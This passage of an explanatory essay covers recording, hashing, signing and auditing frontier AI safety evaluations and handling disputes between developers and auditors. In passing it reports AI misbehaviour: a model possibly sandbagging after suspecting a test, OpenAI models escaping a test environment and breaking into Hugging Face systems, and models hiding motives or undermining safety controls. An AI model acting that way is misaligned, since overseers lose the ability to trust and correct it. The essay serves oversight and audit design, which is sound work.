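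Any model over the one-attempt limit is also over the ten-attempt limit, but not necessarily the reverse. A model that solves 30% of the tasks with one attempt at each will solve at least 30% with ten. The regulator could record this by making the class for the one-attempt limit a subclass of the class for the ten-attempt limit. Heron would still not appear on the list, because it is below the one-attempt limit. The regulator needs Heron's score with ten attempts to find out that it is over the rival's limit.

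If the two companies used different tasks, there would be no such relation, and OWL could not create one. For loose matches, W3C has a vocabulary called the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS). It lets an author say that two terms are a close match, or that one is broader than the other, without making an OWL reasoner treat members of one class as members of the other. If A is a close match to B and B to C, the software does not conclude that A is a close match to C. This prevents a chain of small differences from linking two terms that have little in common. A regulator can use close matches to find similar tests for a person to read, but not to count how many models are over a common limit.

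A company can change the meaning of its own terms. According to its contents list, Anthropic's August report includes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A chart of whether each Claude model had crossed "the automation threshold" could therefore change direction because Anthropic redefined the threshold. METR's doubt about the July models concerns an early warning threshold, so the record should link that doubt to the exact definition METR applied. Otherwise, a later redefinition could make the doubt appear to concern something else.

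### Objections and replies

Once a record contains objections and replies to them, software can work out which claims can still be accepted. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the usual theory for doing this in 1995. It uses only a list of which arguments attack which, not the content of the arguments.

Take four arguments about cyber trial 7:

- A: Heron lacks the skill to break into the practice networks, because it failed all forty attempts.
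- B: Heron wrote "this is probably a test", so it may have held back.
- C: Heron wrote the same sentence just as often in trials where it succeeded.
- D: Those other trials were harmless coding tasks, in which Heron had no reason to hold back.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. The software first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

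| Arguments in the record | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | None |
| A, B | B | A |
| A, B, C | A, C | B |
| A, B, C, D | B, D | A, C |

The status of the developer's claim, A, changes with each new entry. When C defeats B, nobody has to delete an old "in doubt" flag, as with s(CASP), the reasoner for Assurance 2.0.

But the software treats C as a good reply merely because nobody has answered it. A developer could reply to every objection with "we disagree" and get all its claims accepted until the auditor answered.

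The parties can run the calculation once for each side. If the developer accepts C and the auditor rejects it, A is accepted in the developer's version but not in the auditor's. Comparing the two results gives a list of the disputed claims. Tracing the attacks back from A shows that the parties disagree about C, specifically about whether Heron's behaviour in harmless tasks is a guide to its behaviour in a practice break-in. They could run another trial to settle that, which would be more useful than arguing over whether Heron is safe.

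Sometimes two arguments attack each other, as when the developer says its prompts drew out Heron's full ability and the auditor says they did not. The most cautious version of the theory accepts neither. Another version gives two possible outcomes and leaves the choice to the user. The cautious version seems more suitable for a release decision, since a claim still in dispute should not count in favour of release, but it gives a lot of power to anyone who can add a flat denial to the record.

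Dung's basic theory also cannot represent degrees of doubt, which are common in METR's reviews. If somebody entered METR's criticism of the alignment assessment as an attack on Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, the software would reject the conclusion, although METR agreed with it. A more faithful record would contain two arguments for the conclusion, one from the alignment assessment and another from the weeks of public use without a major incident. METR's criticism would attack only the argument from the assessment, so the software would still accept the conclusion. Even then, readers would need the text of the review to learn that METR had weakened the argument without refuting it.

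### Conflicting readings in genetics

ClinVar, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health, collects judgements from laboratories and other groups about whether particular genetic variants cause disease. If one laboratory calls a variant "likely pathogenic" and another calls its significance uncertain, ClinVar keeps each submission under its submitter's name and marks the variant as having conflicting classifications.

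If one laboratory says "pathogenic" and another says "likely pathogenic", the ClinVar database counts them as agreeing. A database of AI safety reviews would need a similar rule for cases where, say, a developer calls a risk "very low" and an auditor calls it "low". People would have to write that rule, and it might be controversial if a company's policy attached different duties to the two terms.

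ClinVar also gives more weight to classifications from recognised expert panels, which have no equivalent in AI safety. When a panel has classified a variant, ClinVar shows the panel's classification as the main one and keeps the individual submissions available.

Genetics also benefits from the fact that laboratories around the world can study the same variant, a specific change in DNA, for decades, and many of them use the same five main categories, from benign to pathogenic. A frontier model may be out of date within months. Usually only its developer and a few invited reviewers can see the important evidence, and the developer decides how much the reviewers see. So although ClinVar is a good template for storing a disagreement about Heron, it helps less with getting an independent second opinion.

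### How OpenAI's outside assessors can raise a dispute

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines one way to get better second opinions. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, usually while working in its offices. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

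In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

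OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary by organization. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms in detail.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December on the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, the dispute goes through these stages:

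1. Transluce raises it with its contact at OpenAI.
2. Transluce can escalate it to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
3. If that is not enough, Transluce can take its concerns to the committee directly.

Every stage of the procedure is inside OpenAI or its parent foundation, though Transluce describes the committee as independent. The procedure Transluce describes covers the conditions of the work. Disagreements about the findings, such as whether a test really measures deception, would instead appear in Transluce's report, over which Transluce has editorial control. That report can't include results from internal-only models, but the committee will receive the complete findings, so it may see disputes that the public never learns about.

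Transluce will also publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. These facts would fit easily into RDF:

```
ex:Request4  a  ex:AccessRequest ;
    ex:madeBy      ex:Auditor ;
    ex:askedFor    ex:TrainingTranscripts ;
    ex:decision    ex:Declined ;
    ex:limits      ex:DeceptionFinding .
```

If each finding were linked to any refusal of access that limited it, a regulator could query for all the findings affected. Without that link, "the auditor found no deception" looks the same whether the auditor read all the transcripts or none of them.

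Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will assess specific claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine safety controls, and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Because the claims are separate, Apollo could accept one and reject another. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

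In a graph, a statement from such a conversation would need a status: confirmed by OpenAI, established independently, or refused confirmation. A refusal would not mean that the statement is false, because OpenAI might refuse either because an employee was mistaken or because the employee was right and the fact is embarrassing. If a program treated "refused" as "disproved", a developer could invalidate an auditor's evidence by declining to confirm it.

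The programme has drawn a lot of criticism, mostly about access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that talking to staff helps outsiders find what they have overlooked. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, accused the company of quietly walking back Altman's promise.

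The assessors' own statements support part of this criticism. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. Less than two months later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called its new arrangement a pilot "towards" such evaluations, with "scoped rules of access". Apollo considers its right to explain the limits publicly essential to the deal.

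OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. A record that put all four groups in one class called "independent assessor" would hide that difference.

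Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms. A developer that denies a request for information should give the evaluator a specific reason. It should make a senior employee formally accountable for its response to the findings, publish which recommendations it will adopt, and report its progress. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, they should also go to a government body if other mechanisms fail. Software could check part of this. A shape could require every recommendation to have a reply, a date and a named person responsible, and a query could list recommendations still open after 90 days.

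## Linking the record to evidence that auditors can trust

An assessor with access to a developer's offices still has to check whether the published claims match the company's files. Heron's system card reports a score of 24% on the laboratory test, but the evidence is a log of Heron's answers that few outsiders will open. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered the log since a given date, but not that the log was accurate on that date.

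### From raw log to published claim

The result goes through at least five steps before a reader sees it:

| Step | What can go wrong | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test software runs 50 tasks and saves the answers | It loads the wrong version of Heron, or web search is down | The model version and tool errors in the log |
| A grading program marks each answer | It marks some correct answers as wrong | A sample of answers, regraded by hand |
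| A script adds up the marks | It counts crashed tasks as failures | Whether the log has 50 complete answers |
| A staff member enters the total | They mistype it or enter a different run | The record against the script's output |
| A writer turns the score into a claim | The claim goes further than the score | The wording against the test conditions |

METR traced a path like this for the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey had 16 participants and was Anthropic's main evidence. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

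METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recounts that eleven people at first thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Four changed their answers to "unlikely", and one never answered the question directly. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

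METR suggested a more accurate summary, in which fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. "Unlikely" was the lowest option on the form, so someone who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer as someone who saw none. METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Cryptography would not have helped, because the problem was how Anthropic summarised the answers, not a change to the file.

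### What a hash shows

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

Suppose the test software computes the hash of Heron's log on March 14 and sends it to the auditor that day. In June the auditor receives the log and computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the log is the same file that existed in March. The auditor needs to have kept the March hash throughout, because if the developer had the only copy, anyone who edited the log could replace the hash too.

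Hashing an RDF graph takes more work, because the same statements can appear in a different order or file format, which changes an ordinary file hash even when the content is the same. *RDF Dataset Canonicalization* (Longley, 2024) sets out W3C's standard solution. Software writes each statement on its own line in a fixed format, gives blank nodes standard labels based on what they connect to, and sorts the lines. Two copies of the same graph then produce the same text and the same hash.

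This method compares statements as written, so the scores 0.24 and 0.240 give different hashes even though they are the same number. Longley warns of a similar problem with language tags, because some programs change their capitalization. A regulator would have to settle such details before companies started exchanging hashes, or it would get false alarms about tampering.

Hashes can also protect the links between records. Heron's record refers to the test suite by name, so if the developer later replaced the ten hardest tasks but kept the name, a reader would wrongly assume that Heron had taken the new version. Herman and Hogan (2023), in *RDF Dataset Canonicalization and Hash Working Group*, suggest attaching a hash to such a link. The reader can then check that the test description is the one the testers used.

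### Signatures and signed mistakes

A digital signature links data to a signer. The developer keeps one key private and publishes a matching one. Software signs the record with the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to confirm that someone with the private key signed exactly that data, but this check cannot detect whether the private key was stolen.

Verifiable credentials are W3C's standard format for signed claims. According to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*, the format gives issuers, holders and verifiers of claims a consistent basis for trust. An auditor could issue a credential stating that it reran laboratory trial 3 and also got 24%. Heron's developer would hold the credential and show it to a regulator, who could check the signature without contacting the auditor.

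W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states that verifying a credential does not imply that its claims are true. If Heron solved 19 tasks and the developer signs a record of 12, the signature is valid but the record is false. The signature becomes useful if somebody later finds the original log, because the developer can't easily deny having reported 12.

People can also sign a false statement in good faith. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One topic was whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide its motives. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

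If Anthropic had signed the first answer, the signature would have passed every check. A follow-up question exposed the problem. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but managed to interview only one before finishing the review.

### Recording where a result came from

W3C's *PROV-O* is an OWL ontology for provenance. It describes entities, such as files, and the activities that use or produce them. An agent, in Dublin Core's summary, is something that bears responsibility for an activity or for an entity's existence. Part of the path behind Heron's score might look like this:

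```
ex:Score3  a  prov:Entity ;
    prov:wasGeneratedBy  ex:Grading3 ;
    prov:wasDerivedFrom  ex:RawLog3 .

ex:Grading3  a  prov:Activity ;
    prov:used               ex:RawLog3 , ex:GraderV4 ;
    prov:wasAssociatedWith  ex:BiologyTeam .

ex:RawLog3  a  prov:Entity ;
    ex:sha256  "9f3c..." .
```

An auditor can trace the score to the log, the version of the grading program and the team responsible. The hash identifies the exact log. The auditor can then run the same grader on it and check whether the total is 12.

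The provenance record is still only its author's account of what happened. A staff member could mark the answers by hand and enter `ex:GraderV4` as the grader. Rerunning the grader might expose this, but only if its marks differed from the staff member's.

### Tests that nobody recorded

Suppose Heron's developer ran the laboratory suite four times, got 38%, 34%, 32% and 24%, and recorded only the last run. The hash of that run's log would match, the signature would be valid and the provenance would be accurate, but the record would omit the other three runs, which all scored above the 30% threshold.

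The test software could make deletions harder to hide by putting the hash of each log into the next one. If somebody deleted the second log, the third would contain a hash that matched no surviving file. An auditor who held the latest hash could also tell if the developer had rebuilt the whole chain. But staff could still run the suite on another computer and never add the result to the chain.

Finding those runs requires evidence from outside the record. Brundage and colleagues propose several sources, including random samples of logs, protected channels for whistleblowers, and rewards for those who report concealment. They also propose compute accounting, which tracks a company's computing power to check that it was used as the company says. This should work better for large training runs than for tests, because a 50-task test uses so little computing power that it would probably go unnoticed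 among the company's other work. An employee who knows about the test is a more promising source.

Auditors can also ask a developer to register its test plan before the results exist. If the plan lists one run, on March 14, the developer has to explain any other runs that are discovered. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without adequate justification.

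### Evidence the public cannot see

The log of a laboratory test might contain working instructions for growing a pathogen, so the developer has good reason not to publish it. A public record can still state that the log exists, what it supports, why it is restricted and who has read it:

```
ex:RawLog3  a  ex:RestrictedEvidence ;
    ex:supports        ex:LabClaim ;
    ex:reasonWithheld  ex:PublicSafety ;
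    ex:readBy          ex:Auditor , ex:Regulator .
```

A query could then list every safety claim that depends on evidence no outsider has read. Anthropic gives some of this information in prose in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It made the text it had redacted available to its internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly, and said some external reviewers would get it too. It planned to ask all these reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

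A hash can reveal a secret that has few possible values. A score out of 50 has 51, so a stranger could hash all of them and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the score before hashing and giving that number only to the auditor. Deleting statements from a published graph has similar risks. Longley warns that a third party might infer the missing data from what is left. For example, a gap in the numbered labels would show that somebody had removed an item.

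The list of who has access can be sensitive too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff that confirming they lack access to something reveals information by exclusion. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives unreleased models animal codenames, such as "playful-panda". A codename would offer little protection if a public graph also linked the model to its developer.

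Keeping the full graph private and publishing a smaller one would be safer. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division for audit reports. The board, relevant executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public would get a summary the auditor had confirmed was fair.

### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

Someone who has seen the full text needs to check whether the company is hiding too much. METR has done this for Anthropic using four criteria, first in its 2025 review of a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and again in 2026 for Opus 4.6:

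| Criterion | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what did Anthropic remove? | Fairly small passages on training data, training methods, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| Justification: are the public reasons right? | Yes | Mostly, with small problems in the labels |
| Balance: does the company's interest in secrecy justify the loss of transparency? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage |
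| Materiality: does the hidden text bear on METR's disagreements? | Details about the scale of training and about Opus 4.1 mattered to METR's assessment | It had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

Anthropic marked every redaction in both public reports. For Opus 4.6, it labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added "operational security". A record with a fixed list of reasons would need to let a company choose more than one reason for a redaction.

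In the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to summarise some of the hidden material on how Opus 4 differed from an earlier model. Readers of the final report learned that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in training scale, so they knew what kind of evidence METR had used, though they did not see the estimate itself. A good record would also include the fact that METR could not directly verify the estimate's accuracy.

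The four criteria apply only to text that a company removes from a report, not to evidence that was never in it. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published the information it shared only in private correspondence. The February section on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to judge, yet METR notes that it relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and the staff survey. A regulator who counted redactions would find none in that section, so each claim should link to its unpublished evidence even when nothing has been redacted.

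METR's own reviews also went through Anthropic's publication review. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about changes in training.

### What auditors take on trust

An auditor's statement that "the evidence supports the claim" can mean very different things depending on what the auditor had to assume. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

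| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months of testing through the model's software interface, plus limited internal information | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
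| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to all models and the right to examine any process | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, Heron's auditor would run some tests of its own but would largely accept the developer's account of laboratory trial 3. At AAL-2, it would repeat a sample of the developer's tests and confirm that customers get the model the developer tested. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to be able to detect cherry-picked results, so it might uncover the three missing runs. It could still miss them if the sample left out the laboratory tests or if staff had spent a long time hiding them.

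A public record should therefore include the level with every audit finding.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 "(at least) very difficult" today and AAL-4 infeasible. One obstacle is that auditors would need to be confident they had not missed anything, when an employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Another is that the information auditors most need is often what the company most needs to protect. Auditors also have to keep monitoring the company after the first inspection, since it can change its systems almost instantly.

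A zero-knowledge proof would partly solve the secrecy problem, because it lets a company prove something about private data without revealing the data. Without showing anyone the log it hashed in March, Heron's developer could in principle prove that the log has fewer than 15 answers marked correct, which puts the score below the 30% threshold. But the proof would not show that the log is accurate, so the developer could still produce a valid proof if it had hashed a false log.

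These methods must also become far more computationally efficient before companies can use them at scale. Researchers have tested a related system for confidential evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models not in commercial use. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, though they called both dates uncertain.

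### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse automatically. For this to work, each certification has to specify the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers. It should also define which changes are large enough to require a review. After such a change, the certification would no longer be current until somebody had reviewed it.

SPARQL can change data as well as search it, so a program could run this after every model update:

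```
DELETE { ?finding  ex:status  ex:Current }
INSERT { ?finding  ex:status  ex:NeedsReview }
WHERE {
  ex:HeronService  ex:runs          ?modelNow .
  ?finding         ex:about         ex:HeronService ;
                   ex:assumesModel  ?modelTested ;
                   ex:status        ex:Current .
  FILTER ( ?modelNow != ?modelTested )
}
```

The program looks up the model that Heron's customers are using and compares it with the model each finding assumes. If the two differ, it changes the finding's status from "current" to "needs review". A second query could then list the safety claims that cite those findings.

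This works only if the entry for `ex:runs` is up to date. If staff forget to change it by hand, every finding stays marked "current". It would be better for the software that loads the model to write the entry, along with a hash of the weights.

Deciding which changes matter is harder. A developer can alter Heron's instructions, filters, memory or access to tools without touching the weights, and any of these changes could affect the risk. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new certification, and they warn auditors against overreacting. If every small adjustment cancelled every finding, most findings would be permanently under review and people would start to ignore the warnings.

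The developer could reduce false alarms by listing separate conditions for each finding. The laboratory finding might depend on the weights, web search and Python, but not on the login page. To catch gradual changes, a program could repeat a short test every week and flag the finding if the score moved by more than a threshold set by a person, such as five percentage points.

Some conditions can't be expressed as a version number. Anthropic's February report on automated research covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR points out that neither the report nor its own review applies to Claude Mythos Preview. Software can easily compare two version names, but it would need an agreed measure of capability to determine which models are "less capable".

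An automatic record could at least help with disputes about dates. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, alleges that Anthropic failed to publish a discussion of Mythos Preview's risks when its own policy required one. It cites evidence that outside partners had the model well before April 7. If Anthropic's release software had logged each grant of access in a queryable record, auditors could have looked up when the first partner got the model.

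Other conditions concern events outside the company. METR wanted Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report to explicitly assume that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, because such a developer might have weaker safeguards and give the model more opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic might see a customer's usage rise, but it couldn't judge the customer's safeguards from that alone, so someone would have to ask the customer and enter the answer in the record.
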